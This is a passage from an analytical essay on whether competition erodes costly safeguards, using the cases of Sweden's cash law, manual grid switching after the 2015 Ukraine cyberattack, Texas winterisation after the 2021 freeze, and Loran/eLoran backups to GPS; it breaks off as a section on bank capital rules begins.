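The number of people is rounded down to the nearest thousand. If 10,000 people lacked access, an average-sized bank would owe 50 million kronor.

The six banks must now also offer firms suitable services for getting change and depositing takings, which shops need to keep accepting cash. The fee does not apply to this new duty. The Post and Telecom Authority can check what the banks do, but the financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, cannot punish them for doing it badly.

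Early reports suggest that shops are complying, mostly because they already accepted cash. *Trots ny lag* (2026), a news agency story published in Dagens PS the day before the law took effect, reports that one of the grocery chain Coop's 800 shops had stopped taking cash after repeated robberies. The law allows this, although the headline says the shop refuses cash despite the law. In the same story, the grocers' association complained that the law does not specify which security risks justify an exception, and that the cost of keeping cash in circulation may fall on a few companies. No authority is responsible for counting refusals, so a gradual fall in acceptance could go unnoticed for some time.

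### The cash machines that failed in 2025

A legal target did not prevent outages at Swedish cash machines in the summer of 2025. Bankomat, which large banks own jointly, runs many of the country's cash machines and had relied on Loomis to fill them. In 2025 it took over the transport itself to make the supply more secure in the long run, but the change went badly. Between May and September, up to 30 per cent of its cash and deposit machines were out of service at times, and some counties had only one or a few working, according to the Riksbank's *Continued challenges for cash* (2026).

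Even so, the banks met the legal target for withdrawals throughout, largely because the rules count the tills of ICA, a supermarket chain, as withdrawal points. ICA shops made up about 41 per cent of the points that banks counted in December 2025, but only customers of ICA Banken and Swedbank can withdraw money there, and only if staff think there is enough in the till.

The target also does not measure capacity. The Post and Telecom Authority calculated that the banks could remove 838 cash machines from Sweden's three largest cities and still comply, because a single machine can put a whole district within 25 kilometres of cash. In an emergency, that machine would have a long queue and would soon be empty. Under the rules for depositing takings, deposit machines count as adequate although they take no coins and limit a firm to roughly 500 to 1,000 kronor a day, which is too little for many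 shops.

In July 2025 the Post and Telecom Authority found one failure under the rules, a shortage of places for firms to deposit takings. It passed the case to Finansinspektionen, which dropped it because the shortage had already ended. Banks respond to the distance that the authority measures. The share of people living too far from a withdrawal point fell from 0.25 per cent in 2023 to 0.21 per cent in 2025, although the number of points had dropped by about a fifth since 2020. The Riksbank wants tighter rules on which points the banks may count.

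### Cards that work without a connection

Sweden has built a second fallback, largely by agreement. In October 2025 the Riksbank, card issuers, card networks, retailers and the companies that process card payments for shops agreed to make cards work offline for essential goods. The arrangement took effect on the same day as the cash law. When data connections fail, customers aged 18 or over can buy food, medicine and fuel with a physical card and its PIN, according to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026). The system was designed to cope with disruptions of up to seven days. The Riksbank is looking into an offline version of Swish, the mobile payment service that nine in ten Swedes use.

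Seven card issuers signed up, along with Visa, Mastercard, four payment processors and the main grocery and pharmacy chains. The Riksbank's governor, Erik Thedéen, said in *Offline card payments should be possible no later than 1 July 2026* (2025) that the bank's regulations cover some of the participants "but far from all". Firms without a legal duty therefore agreed to pay for a new safeguard, which counts against the claim that only a universal mandate can preserve one.

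The companies had good reasons to sign the agreement. A shop that can take cards during an outage keeps its sales, so much of the benefit goes to the firm that pays. The companies also need one another, because an offline terminal is useless if the customer's bank blocks offline payments. A terminal without a connection cannot check the customer's balance, so somebody must accept the risk that the account holds too little money, and firms can accept that risk more easily if their rivals do the same. The Riksbank led the talks and monitors the result. The agreement was voluntary for many of the companies that signed it, but the Riksbank can call for legislation when firms refuse to cooperate, as it says it will over instant payments if the banks have not acted by March 2027.

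### Whether cash is worth the money

Finansinspektionen opposed the duty on shops to accept cash and the new bank services. It argued that cash makes money laundering harder to trace, and that some of the people who depend on cash would gain more from digital tools they could use. The bankers' association objected that nobody has a workable business model for cash services, so the state should take responsibility for the basic infrastructure. The government expects no extra cost for shops and a limited cost for banks, though it could not estimate the amount for banks.

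Offline card payments are probably a cheaper fallback than cash for a short network failure. Cards already account for about 92 per cent of people's most recent shop purchases, so customers have the cards, shops have the terminals, and no cash has to be transported. The government's bill does not compare the costs of the two, so this is a judgement about likely costs.

Unlike offline cards, cash works for teenagers, people without a bank account and anyone who has forgotten a PIN. It also works when the card system itself fails or a power cut outlasts the terminal's battery. If Sweden relied on cards alone, its ordinary payments and its backup would depend on the same banks and the same two foreign card networks. That seems a poor way to save money when the danger is a deliberate attack. But people can use cash in a crisis only if they have withdrawn it beforehand. Only 56 per cent of Swedes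 say they ever use a cash machine, down from 71 per cent in 2023, so the Riksbank's advice to keep 1,000 kronor at home matters about as much as the duty on shops.

### Why Sweden could do this alone

Sweden did not need any other country to adopt the same rule. Where customers buy close to home, a national rule can cover almost all the competing shops. People in Malmö, for example, buy their milk from shops they can easily reach, and nearly all of those are in Sweden. The government lists the German chain Lidl among the shops that the law covers, so foreign ownership gives Lidl no advantage over a Swedish grocer. The government expects the law to have no effect on competition between firms.

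It also helped that the law required very few grocers to change, since 95 per cent already took cash. Restoring cash at other shops, a quarter of which refuse it, would have been much harder, and parliament has not tried. It has only asked the government to investigate extending the duty to certain public services (Riksdag, *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*).

Some competitors escape the rule. It doesn't cover online pharmacies, because they have no staffed till, and a food shop can avoid it by replacing all its cashiers with self-scanning. Physical pharmacies are more vulnerable to this competition than food shops. The state fixes the prices and margins of the subsidised prescription medicines that bring in most of their revenue, so they cannot raise those prices to pay for handling cash. If customers move online, the remaining physical pharmacies will have to spread the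 cost of handling cash over fewer sales. The law allows a pharmacy to stop taking cash if that cost threatens to close it.

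## Manual switching in Ukraine's power grid and winter protection in Texas

Sweden passed its cash law before an emergency had tested the fallback. Three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine had to use their fallback, manual switching, on 23 December 2015, when hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, worked the breakers (the large switches that connect and disconnect power lines) by hand, and restored power within about six hours.

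According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on interviews with the companies' staff, the hackers struck all three companies within half an hour. They connected to the control systems remotely, using what the companies believe were stolen logins, and opened the breakers as an operator would. They also tried to slow the repairs by wiping computers, corrupting the devices that relay commands to substations and scheduling some servers' backup power supplies to switch off. The US government attributes the attack to the Russian state.

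Automation had made these companies attractive targets. The hackers could open breakers at many substations from a distance because the distributors had installed remote controls, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a study from E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat warnings. Fortunately, the distributors had also kept the old manual controls.

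E&E News reported that those manual controls dated from the Soviet era. Nobody seems to have kept them as a defence against hackers, so they were probably not an inefficiency kept on purpose. In *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, Lee and Conway credit the quick recovery largely to operators who still knew how to run the grid by hand and were used to coping with lightning strikes and broken equipment. Ordinary breakdowns had probably given them the practice that other organisations need drills to get.

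Lee and Conway, who both helped to investigate the attack, think people are wrong to see the six-hour recovery as a defensive success. The distributors had no automation for almost a year afterwards. The blackout was also small by national standards, as E-ISAC points out, so it is weak evidence of whether crews could run a whole country's grid by hand for weeks. Attacks have since become faster. The malware in a second attack on Ukraine a year later could do in 45 seconds what took about 20 people 45 minutes by hand in 2015.

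### The American study of simpler controls

American utilities had gone further than Ukraine's in replacing manual controls, and in June 2016 four US senators introduced a bill to study whether to bring some back. At a hearing that July, Angus King of Maine proposed "analog and human intervention" at certain critical points, which utilities would try voluntarily. He and his co-sponsor Martin Heinrich insisted they did not want to dumb down the grid. Duane Highley, who ran an electricity cooperative in Arkansas, supported the bill but asked Congress to avoid one-size-fits-all rules (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, hearing record, *S. 3018, The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act*, 2017).

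Congress passed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in December 2019 as part of the annual defence act. The Act set up a two-year pilot programme in which national laboratories and energy companies would look for weaknesses and evaluate ways to isolate the most critical control systems, according to the Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)*. Utility Dive reported that the options in the bill's text included "analog and nondigital control systems". The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019) put the cost at $11.5 million and said the bill gave federal agencies no new regulatory power.

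The programme produced mostly documents. The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists a searchable collection of more than 75 security standards, 20 categories of weakness in industrial control systems, and a model layout for securing such systems. A national strategy, released in June 2022 according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)*, encourages engineers to consider cyberattacks from the start of a design. In December 2025 the department still described its final report as "coming soon". Better design may prevent more damage than hand switches would, but the Act did not require any utility to keep or restore a manual control.

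Critics doubted that utilities should pursue manual operation. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, told E&E News that doing so at the expense of cyberdefences was "a step backward". Marty Edwards, who led the federal team for industrial cybersecurity, thought it much easier to keep enough people for manual work in one small region than across several states. BRINK News' *Utilities Cybersecurity* quotes a warning that companies in industrialised countries lack experienced staff like those who made Ukraine's repairs.

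The International Energy Agency (IEA) also draws a general lesson about resilience from Ukraine's experience, that refitting old systems costs more than designing them well in the first place. A utility that removes its manual controls may therefore save a little each year but face a much larger bill if it later wants them back. One of the experts who wanted some simpler controls back remembered people like "Fred", who used to sleep at the substation and would change a setting when asked. Hiring a few such operators for the most important substations would be an annual cost, and they would need training.

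Some of the manual fallback has survived in the United States. FERC (2017), the federal energy regulator, asked eight utilities how they would restart the grid after a blackout without their remote control systems. All eight said they could, but more slowly and with many more people. Staff at substations would read voltages and report them to the control room, where colleagues would mark the state of the grid with coloured pins on paper diagrams. Most substations lack the food, water and toilets for a long stay. One utility had arranged helicopters in case crews could not travel by road.

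The study probably makes the industry look better than it is. FERC chose utilities it considered competent, all of which had volunteered, and relied on documents, visits and discussions instead of switching anything off. The industry's own assessment, the North American Transmission Forum's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), compares manual operation to a spare tyre. Utilities cannot keep it up indefinitely, partly because the same people would have to run the grid by hand and repair it.

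By 2026 utilities were working on ways to run the grid without its digital layer, in a voluntary effort nicknamed the MacGyver Project. Kauffman's *The 'MacGyver Project'* describes one part of this effort, which is keeping the pistol-grip handles that let staff open or close a circuit at a substation. Unlike Ukraine's manual controls, these handles would be an inefficiency kept on purpose.

Competition explains little of this history, because the company that owns the local wires normally has no rival in its area. American utilities replaced much of their manual equipment anyway, because they wanted the better view of the grid that automation gave them. Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, told E&E News that the industry had been "almost blind" to the security risks in its rush to automate.

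### Ten years of advice in Texas

Power stations do compete in Texas, where the danger was cold weather. Insulation and heaters can keep a plant's pipes and instruments from freezing, but they cost money and bring in no revenue in a mild winter. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that carries most of the state's electricity, and that grid has only a few links to others.

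In February 2011, a freeze shut down power plants and brought rolling blackouts to three quarters of Texas, according to T&D World's *Texas' Big Freeze*. FERC and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the industry's reliability standards, told plant owners in detail how to prepare for the next freeze. A state law called for reports on how well plants were prepared but did not require owners to protect the plants.

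Ten years later, 26 generating units in ERCOT still had no winter plan. Many other owners seem to have overestimated how much cold their equipment could withstand. In the February 2021 storm, 81 per cent of the outages caused by freezing in Texas and neighbouring grids happened at temperatures above the minimum at which the unit was supposed to work.

On the evening of 14 February 2021, demand in ERCOT reached a winter record of more than 69 gigawatts (GW). Early the next morning, with about a third of generating capacity out of service, ERCOT ordered utilities to cut customers off to keep the whole grid from collapsing. *The Texas Deep Freeze of February 2021*, by Hartley, Medlock and Hung, shows that almost 4.5 million customers, usually households or businesses, were without power at the worst point. More than 10 million people lost power, some for up to 96 hours. At least 210 people died,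 and estimates of the economic losses run from $80 billion to $130 billion, according to Lo Prete and Blumsack (2023), in *Enhancing the reliability of bulk power systems*.

Texas nominally had enough power stations, but too many of them could not run when people needed them. Every type of plant lost output. Freezing caused 44.2 per cent of the outages, output cuts and failed starts at ERCOT's plants between 8 and 20 February, and fuel problems, mostly a shortage of natural gas, caused another 31.4 per cent. In ERCOT's own figures, which measure lost capacity, fuel accounts for a smaller share, but Hartley and colleagues report that fuel shortages were responsible for about a third of the gas-fired capacity that was out.

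### Why very high prices did not buy enough protection

Some American grids have a capacity market, which pays power plants to be available. Texas has an "energy-only" market, in which a plant earns money only by selling electricity and short-term services such as reserves. To reward plants that can run in an emergency, the grid operator, ERCOT, adds a premium to the electricity price when reserves run low. The premium is usually zero, but in 2021 it could push the price to $9,000 per megawatt-hour.

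In theory, this should have paid for a good deal of insulation. Prices stayed extremely high for almost two and a half days during the storm. A plant that sold 100 megawatts (MW) at $9,000 per megawatt-hour for 60 hours would take in $54 million. If such a storm comes once in 30 years, and the plant would otherwise have frozen, protection brings in an average of $1.8 million a year before fuel costs. El Paso Electric, a Texas utility outside ERCOT, spent about $4.5 million in total on winter upgrades at its local plants after 2011. This rough comparison suggests that many owners could have made money from winter protection without any law requiring it.

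Owners may not have seen it that way. A rare disaster barely shows in yearly accounts, and owners also had poor information about the risk. Before the storm, ERCOT's most extreme winter scenario assumed a peak demand of 67.2 GW, but demand would have reached an estimated 76.8 GW without the blackouts. Unexpected failures at coal, gas and nuclear plants were more than two and a half times as large as the worst case had allowed for. In its assessment for that winter, ERCOT also did not consider that very high demand and widespread plant failures might happen together, though severe cold can cause both.

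A gas plant's owner also could not be sure of collecting the high price, because insulating the plant does not help if the gas supplier's wells freeze. The owner could store oil on site and install equipment to burn it, but that is a further expense. Without that backup, the $54 million depends on the supplier's winter protection.

The high price still understated the harm. Across all the affected grids, utilities cut off at most 23,418 MW at any one time. Suppose they had cut off that much for 96 hours, which is certainly an overestimate. Even the lower estimate of the losses, $80 billion, would then come to about $36,000 per megawatt-hour of missing electricity, four times the maximum price. Some of the damage came from the cold itself, so this figure does not measure what each unit of electricity was worth. Most of the loss fell on people who owned no power plant, so plant owners had too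 little reason to prevent it.

Lo Prete and Blumsack accept that high prices and penalties reduce this problem without solving it, but they doubt that a capacity market would have done better. Other American markets had penalties for failing to deliver, but these were lower than the $9,000 that a frozen Texas plant was already losing. They blame the market's design less than poor planning and a failure to see how much the gas and electricity systems depended on each other.

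### Whether competition was to blame

Plants in ERCOT were not clearly worse prepared for winter than plants in grids with other market designs, which suggests that competition did not remove winter protection. In the Southwest Power Pool, the grid to the north, 49 generating units, or 15 per cent, had no winter plan, compared with 7 per cent in ERCOT. Many plants in different markets had also left the same few parts exposed. FERC and NERC calculated that protecting four types of component would have reduced outages by 67 per cent in ERCOT, 47 per cent in the Southwest Power Pool and 55 per cent in the southern part of the Midcontinent grid, to the east.

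El Paso Electric is better evidence for the competitive explanation. It is a regulated utility that generates its own power and delivers it to its own customers, so it was less likely to lose sales to a cheaper generator. After 2011 it improved its old plants and built a new station that could run at −10°F (−23°C) and burn oil if the gas stopped. When its gas deliveries fell short in 2021, it switched to oil and did not have to cut anyone off. However, the cold spell was shorter there than in the rest of Texas, and this one utility may simply have had cautious managers.

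Wesley Oliphant, a veteran of the Texas transmission business, told T&D World that even regulated companies find it hard to persuade regulators and ratepayers to pay for protection against unlikely events. He also thinks Texas generators lacked "market or other incentives" to prepare.

Competition may well have made Texas owners less willing to pay for winter protection, but the failure could have happened without competition. Owners in neighbouring grids ignored the same voluntary advice. Even without rivals, an owner could ignore it because the risk seemed remote and he expected other people to suffer most of the damage.

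Texas also lacked strong connections to other grids, which are a form of redundancy. Brad Jones, who took over ERCOT after the storm, argued that more lines would not have helped, because neighbouring grids had no power to send. Robert Kondziolka, a former transmission director in Arizona, replied that more lines could have helped at the start, before power ran short everywhere, and that this might have given ERCOT time to avoid its worst mistakes. They could both be right, since Jones's evidence is mainly about the height of the storm.

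### The 2021 mandate

In June 2021 Texas passed a law that replaced the advice with requirements. Generators had to prepare their plants by 1 December, and their chief executives had to confirm in writing that they had done so. ERCOT planned to inspect more than 300 units, which accounted for about 85 per cent of the electricity lost in the storm. The state's utility commission could fine violators up to $1 million per day for each incident. The first rules for plants relied on a report about good practice that had been available since 2012.

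Jones said three generating companies spent tens of millions of dollars on winter protection before the state wrote any rules. A recent disaster can evidently lead companies to restore a safeguard without a law, at least for a while.

The fine is small next to what a plant can lose in a storm. Even after the state lowered the maximum electricity price to $5,000 per megawatt-hour in January 2022, a frozen 100 MW plant would lose $12 million a day at that price. The mandate still helps because inspectors can act in a mild winter, when an unprotected plant loses nothing in the market. It also makes winter protection depend less on the owner's estimate of the odds of a severe storm.

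According to Peevey and Gutman's *Taming the Wild West* (2024), the law treated gas companies with "more leniency" than power generators and the owners of transmission lines. This was strange, since problems with gas supply were a major cause of the blackout. Gas facilities that the state considers critical must prepare for winter, and another law aims to keep electricity flowing to fuel producers during a shortage, but a plant owner can still obey every rule and have no fuel.

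ERCOT's direct links to other grids had a capacity of only 1,220 MW in December 2020, little more than 1 per cent of the capacity of its own plants. This isolation limited the help Texas could import in 2021. It also means that a state rule covers nearly all the power stations that compete for ERCOT's customers, so few rivals can undercut the generators that comply. Like Sweden with its grocers, Texas did not need other governments to adopt the same rule.

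The grid then came through two major winter storms without rolling blackouts, although demand in both exceeded the peak measured in 2021. Peevey and Gutman compare how much spare generation remained at the tightest point:

| Storm | Lowest operating reserves | Rolling blackouts |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 1,262 MW | Yes |
| December 2022 | 3,452 MW | No |
| January 2024 | Just under 5,000 MW | No |

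In 2021, 45 GW of generating capacity went offline, or about 34 GW counting wind and solar plants at the output they could normally have delivered. Peevey and Gutman credit winter protection and other changes to the market with keeping plants running in the later storms.

That seems likely, but the 2022 storm was a milder test than the 2021 one. Temperatures fell into the teens Fahrenheit (roughly −7 to −11°C) in December 2022, while Dallas had reached −2°F (−19°C) in 2021. ERCOT also gained batteries, adding 1,790 MW between the 2021 and 2022 storms and another 2,171 MW during 2023. But batteries cannot explain the whole improvement. Most of ERCOT's batteries run for about two hours, and between the two storms Texas closed about 2,500 MW of coal and gas plants, more than the battery capacity it added.

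ERCOT was less successful when it tried to buy extra reserves. Before the winter of 2023–24, it asked for 3,000 MW, received offers for 11 MW from customers willing to reduce their demand, and cancelled the plan.

Winter protection also wears out. El Paso Electric tests its equipment every year, checks for deteriorated insulation, and trains new employees to keep a plant running in freezing weather. Owners in ERCOT will have to do the same through a run of mild winters, when skipping the work saves money and only an inspector is likely to notice.

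## Backups to satellite navigation, dropped by some states and kept by others

No one can order rival states to keep their backups in the way that Texas could order its generators to prepare for winter. The risk of attack might lead states to keep them anyway. Satellite navigation can help test this, because several states had the same backup and had to decide whether to keep it once satellites seemed to make it unnecessary.

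### Weak signals from space and strong ones from the ground

The United States runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), which broadcasts from satellites nearly 13,000 miles up. Its signals are so weak at ground level that a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming). The United States also published the signal's format so that anyone could use it. As a result, a reasonably skilled hacker can now imitate the signal and make a receiver report a false position (spoofing), according to *Decades-old budget lies still harming National Security* (2026) by the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for backups to GPS. Phone networks and other systems also take the exact time from GPS, so jamming affects more than ships and aircraft.

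Loran, short for long-range navigation, is a radio system that Allied forces used in the Second World War. A later version, Loran-C, broadcasts from tall masts at about 100 kHz, a low frequency that carries far beyond the horizon. Some transmitters in the American network had more than a megawatt of power, and each site had its own caesium clocks, as NCSLI Measure's *The End of an Era* explains. Loran could therefore supply accurate time without satellites.

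A ship's receiver finds its position by comparing when signals from different stations arrive. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second. If station A's signal takes 100 millionths of a second less to arrive than station B's, the ship is 30 kilometres closer to A, which places it on a particular curve on the map. Comparing A with a third station gives another curve, and the ship is where the two cross.

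Loran-C was accurate to about 460 metres. The modernised version, eLoran, adds better clocks and transmitters, and local stations that broadcast corrections. *The Global Loran / eLoran Infrastructure Evolution* (Narins, 2014) reports that in a 2005 test in Boston harbour, 95 per cent of eLoran positions were accurate to within 16.4 metres. eLoran does not give altitude. An enemy would need a powerful transmitter to jam it, and that transmitter would be easy to locate.

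### The American closure

Congress spent $159 million between 1997 and 2006 on turning Loran-C into eLoran. The Department of Transportation then asked a team of experts whether the country needed it. Bradford Parkinson, the first chief architect of GPS, chaired the team. The team unanimously recommended finishing the upgrade, which was about 70 per cent complete, and keeping eLoran for 20 years as the national backup to GPS (Parkinson, Doherty and colleagues, 2009, *Independent Assessment Team (IAT) Summary of Initial Findings on eLoran*). Senior officials adopted eLoran as the backup in March 2007, and the Department of Homeland Security announced the decision in February 2008.

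About a year later, the same department cut Loran's funding to zero, according to Nextgov's *Obama proposes terminating system that backs up GPS* (2009). The White House Office of Management and Budget expected to save $36 million in 2010 and $190 million over five years. Its *Terminations, Reductions, and Savings* (2009) argued that Loran-C was obsolete, had few users left and, in its current state, could not back up GPS. It added that several departments already had backups for their critical uses of GPS, and that closing Loran would not prevent the country from building a national backup later.

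The budget office had a point about the system's current state, since the upgrade was unfinished, although all 18 transmitters in the contiguous states were ready. Its confidence in the other backups is harder to defend, because Parkinson's team had found that the spare clocks in phone networks lasted from a few seconds to a few hours and often performed poorly. According to GPS World, the government did not release the team's report to the public until industry representatives had fought a long freedom-of-information battle for it.

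FPRI's *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010) objected that the claimed saving of $190 million left out the cost of shutting the system down, which Parkinson's team had put at $146 million. In the team's worst case, running Loran and completing eLoran would have cost $57 million a year, or $285 million over five years. Closing Loran therefore saved roughly $140 million over that period, or $28 million a year. At that price, a backup pays for itself if it has a 1 per cent chance each year of preventing $2.8 billion of damage.

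The administration ended Loran as part of an effort to cut about $17 billion from the next year's budget, and no rival forced it to save the money. Loran supplied about 0.2 per cent of the planned cut. It was easy to cut because the Coast Guard paid for it, while most of the benefit would have gone to airlines, phone companies and other agencies. FPRI called Loran "an orphan", and Parkinson's team had noticed that no single agency could claim "ownership" of the benefit.

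Congress allowed the closure of Loran-C once the Coast Guard certified that it would not harm maritime safety and the Secretary of Homeland Security certified that GPS did not need Loran as a backup. Most of the signal stopped on 8 February 2010, despite experts' advice to keep it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Termination of the Loran-C Signal* lists among the exceptions five stations that stayed on for a short time under agreements with Canada or Russia.

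In 2014 Congress temporarily stopped the Coast Guard from dismantling the remaining LORAN-C infrastructure. In 2018 it told the Secretary of Transportation to set up a land-based backup for GPS timing, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the government's page *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*. That left the funding to later budgets, and eight years later there is still no national system. In June 2026 a House subcommittee was again examining possible complements to GPS, according to Inside GNSS's *Congress Weighs the State of U.S. PNT* (2026).

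In October 2026 a Pentagon official mentioned "ground-based GPS" in connection with a plan to protect domestic military bases. In RNTF's *GPS Backup at Home* (2026), board member Dana Goward complains that the official gave no details, including whether civilians could use it. The expert team had warned in 2006 that Loran would be cheap to keep but expensive to re-establish.

### South Korea and the other states that kept Loran

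South Korea had two Loran-C stations when North Korea began jamming GPS near the border. Narins gives South Korean figures for three episodes. In August 2010 the jamming lasted four days and affected 15 aircraft, a warship and 181 mobile phone masts. In 2011 it lasted 11 days and affected 106 aircraft and 10 ships. In 2012 it lasted 16 days and affected 1,016 aircraft and 254 ships.

South Korea's government decided to upgrade to eLoran. It first planned five transmitters and 43 correction stations to cover the whole country, then cut this to three transmitters and two correction stations for the sea off the west coast. In December 2026 it announced three more transmitters for the east and south coasts, but gave no sites, dates or budget. RNTF's *GPS Backup* (2026), which reprints part of a TechTimes report on the plan, cites a South Korean politician who counted 78 days of jamming in 2024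 and 248 in 2025. RNTF finds it odd that some of the existing transmitters reportedly have only 50 to 100 kilowatts, when some of Japan's had 4 megawatts.

South Korea announced this expansion after the jamming had eased. *North Korean GPS jamming along border has plummeted this year, data shows* (Kim, 2026) reports that officials confirmed a sharp fall in 2026, though their monitoring equipment had also developed more faults. A private firm might have cancelled the project once the jamming eased.

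China, Russia and Saudi Arabia also kept ground-based systems, and Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* lists all three as still providing service in 2026. By 2014 Saudi Arabia had upgraded its five stations and was considering requiring ships passing through the Red Sea to carry receivers. Russia had 14 stations of a compatible system called Chayka and was looking into an upgrade, largely to cover Arctic shipping. China had six stations and may have been upgrading them.

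### Why Europe closed its stations and Britain is building new ones

European countries depended on one another's stations, because a receiver needs signals from at least three to find its position. In 2014 Britain was helping to pay for a German station, and France was paying for a Danish one. Norway had announced that it would stop operating its four stations, and French support was in doubt. Most European stations closed at the end of 2015. Britain kept its transmitter at Anthorn, but with so few other stations left, it was useful mainly for time. Each withdrawal made the system less worthwhile for the countries that stayed, just as each Swedish shop that stopped taking cash made cash less worthwhile for the shops that still accepted it.

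Britain is now rebuilding the network and plans four more transmission sites. It has funded a service that is due to cover England, Wales and the Channel by 2030, and Scotland, Ireland and the North Sea from 2032. France has agreed to join but has not announced whether it will build its own system or extend the British one.

The Ministry of Defence also wants a version that troops can take with them. In May 2026 it awarded a £6 million contract for a two-year programme, Urgent Compass, to a group led by the defence firm QinetiQ. In its announcement, reprinted in RNTF's *UK Armed Forces better protected with new jamming-proof navigation tech* (2026), the government promises a deployable system by April 2028. But in I-Connect007's *Team Elaris Wins £6 Million Contract to Prove Satellite Navigation Alternatives* (2026), QinetiQ describes the goal as only a "solution concept" that will inform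 later demonstration and production. The sum looks more suited to designing a system than to equipping an army with it. RNTF, normally an enthusiast, calls the phrase "jamming-proof" in the government's headline a bit overstated.

### Navigation by the stars in the US Navy

Sailors had an older backup that needs no transmitters. A navigator uses a sextant to measure the angle of a star above the horizon and works out the ship's position from several such sightings. A skilled navigator can get within about 1.5 miles, according to the Los Angeles Times article *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation*.

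The US Navy dropped celestial navigation gradually. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the Navy's training programme at civilian universities stopped teaching it in 2000 and that the Naval Academy removed it in 2006. Officer Candidate School, a third way to become an officer, did not teach it either. The Los Angeles Times dates the end of the Academy's full course to 1998, so some shorter lessons may have continued until 2006. The Navy also ended the training in the fleet in 2006.

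The US Navy brought back training in celestial navigation for ship navigators in 2011 and for Naval Academy students in 2015. Academy staff mentioned cyberattacks, but Arneson points out that electrical faults and failed satellites are also reasons to have an alternative to satellite navigation. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a ship had been lost or stranded because its officers could not use a sextant.

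The Academy's new lesson lasts three hours. Students learn the theory from slides, but "they do not learn to use the sextant", its spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator. Some midshipmen get practice on sailing boats and summer cruises. The Navy's school for surface warfare officers in Newport provides 26 hours of lessons and sextant practice.

The critics are right that three hours will not produce a navigator, but a warship probably needs only a few people who can find its position by the stars, and the Newport course matters more for them. They also have to keep practising. Parkinson's team found that some traditional navigation skills had declined because sailors with GPS had fewer occasions to use them. The team based its case for eLoran on receivers that switch over automatically when GPS fails, so the crew needs no special skill.

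### Does a military threat preserve backups?

If rivalry simply pushed states to cut inefficient spending, the most threatened states would have dropped Loran first, to spend the money on weapons. The table compares what eight states did with the danger each faced. The last column gives other possible reasons for their choices.

| State | Ground-based system | Danger to satellite navigation | Other possible reasons |
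|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Closed in 2010 | Little interference at home | Owns GPS; costly stations in Alaska |
| Norway | Announced closure by 2014 | Borders Russia | Changes of government |
| Japan | Announced closure by 2014 | Near North Korea and China | Access to GPS |
| Britain | Kept one station, now adding four | Jamming abroad, solar storms | Industrial policy |
| South Korea | Upgraded, now expanding | Repeated North Korean jamming | Relies on foreign satellites |
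| Saudi Arabia | Upgraded | Jamming in nearby waters | Relies on foreign satellites |
| Russia | Kept | Rivalry with the United States | Arctic shipping |
| China | Kept | Rivalry with the United States | Its own satellites came late |

These cases do not fit the simple prediction that competition removes costly safeguards. South Korea faced the most persistent jamming from an enemy and expanded its backup, while the United States closed its own when it faced little interference at home. But Norway and Japan both planned to close their stations despite having dangerous neighbours, so a threat is not enough to preserve a backup. With so few countries, the pattern is suggestive at best.

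Some states may have kept their ground stations partly because they depended on satellites that another country controlled. South Korea and Saudi Arabia could not be as sure of GPS as the United States could. Russia and China have their own satellites, but China completed its global system only in 2020, and Russia's had serious gaps in the 2000s, so both had good reason to keep ground stations running in the meantime. Their satellites now work well and the ground stations are still on the air, which weakens this explanation. It also does not explain why Norway and Japan, which relied on American satellites, planned to close their stations.

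Costs differed too. Parkinson's team found $289 million in overdue repairs in the American network, $245 million of it for Alaska. Britain had built Anthorn cheaply, hired a company to run it and split the bill among several agencies. A compact country can cover its waters with a few stations, which makes the decision to keep Loran easier. But even in America, finishing and extending eLoran would have cost only about half as much as putting one new GPS satellite in orbit, so the expense was hardly a military handicap. Loran also doesn't slow weapons down, as requiring a human to approve each shot would.

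Industrial policy is plainly part of Britain's motive for building a backup. The government's announcement of Urgent Compass mentions skilled jobs, private investment and exports, and a British company that sells eLoran abroad would benefit even if nobody ever jammed a British ship. The threat of jamming still matters, because foreign buyers want the technology as protection against it. The UK government's *UK Space Strategy* (2026) warns that adversaries are investing in ways to disrupt satellites, which it says underpin 18 per cent of Britain's GDP. But severe solar storms, which were on Britain's official list of national risks by 2012, would be a reason to have a backup even in a peaceful world.

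Parkinson's team hoped that eLoran would also deter enemies from jamming GPS. That works only if ships, aircraft and phone networks have eLoran receivers, and manufacturers and users will not invest in receivers while they doubt that the signal will last. The team therefore warned the American government that making no decision would amount to closing the system.

South Korea upgraded its backup after North Korea disrupted hundreds of flights, but some states acted before suffering such harm. Saudi Arabia had modernised its stations by 2014, well before the recent severe jamming in the Strait of Hormuz, and some experts now think its network could help ships there. Britain is acting before any comparable disruption at home, though after years of watching it happen elsewhere. The United States has had the same warnings and more expert advice than most, but Goward concedes that interference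 there "has not yet become a huge problem".

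## Bank capital rules, an international minimum and its loosening

Each government could decide whether to keep its Loran stations. Bank supervisors, by contrast, agreed in 1988 on a minimum capital standard for nearly all rivals, which is the remedy that the competitive argument recommends. Almost four decades have passed, so there has been time to see whether the standard lasts.

The standard concerns *capital*, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners. Suppose a bank has lent out $100, of which $8 came from its owners and $92 from depositors and other lenders. If borrowers fail to repay $8, the owners lose all the money they put in, but the bank can still repay the $92. With a loss of $9, the bank is $1 short, and either the depositors and other lenders or the government must cover it.

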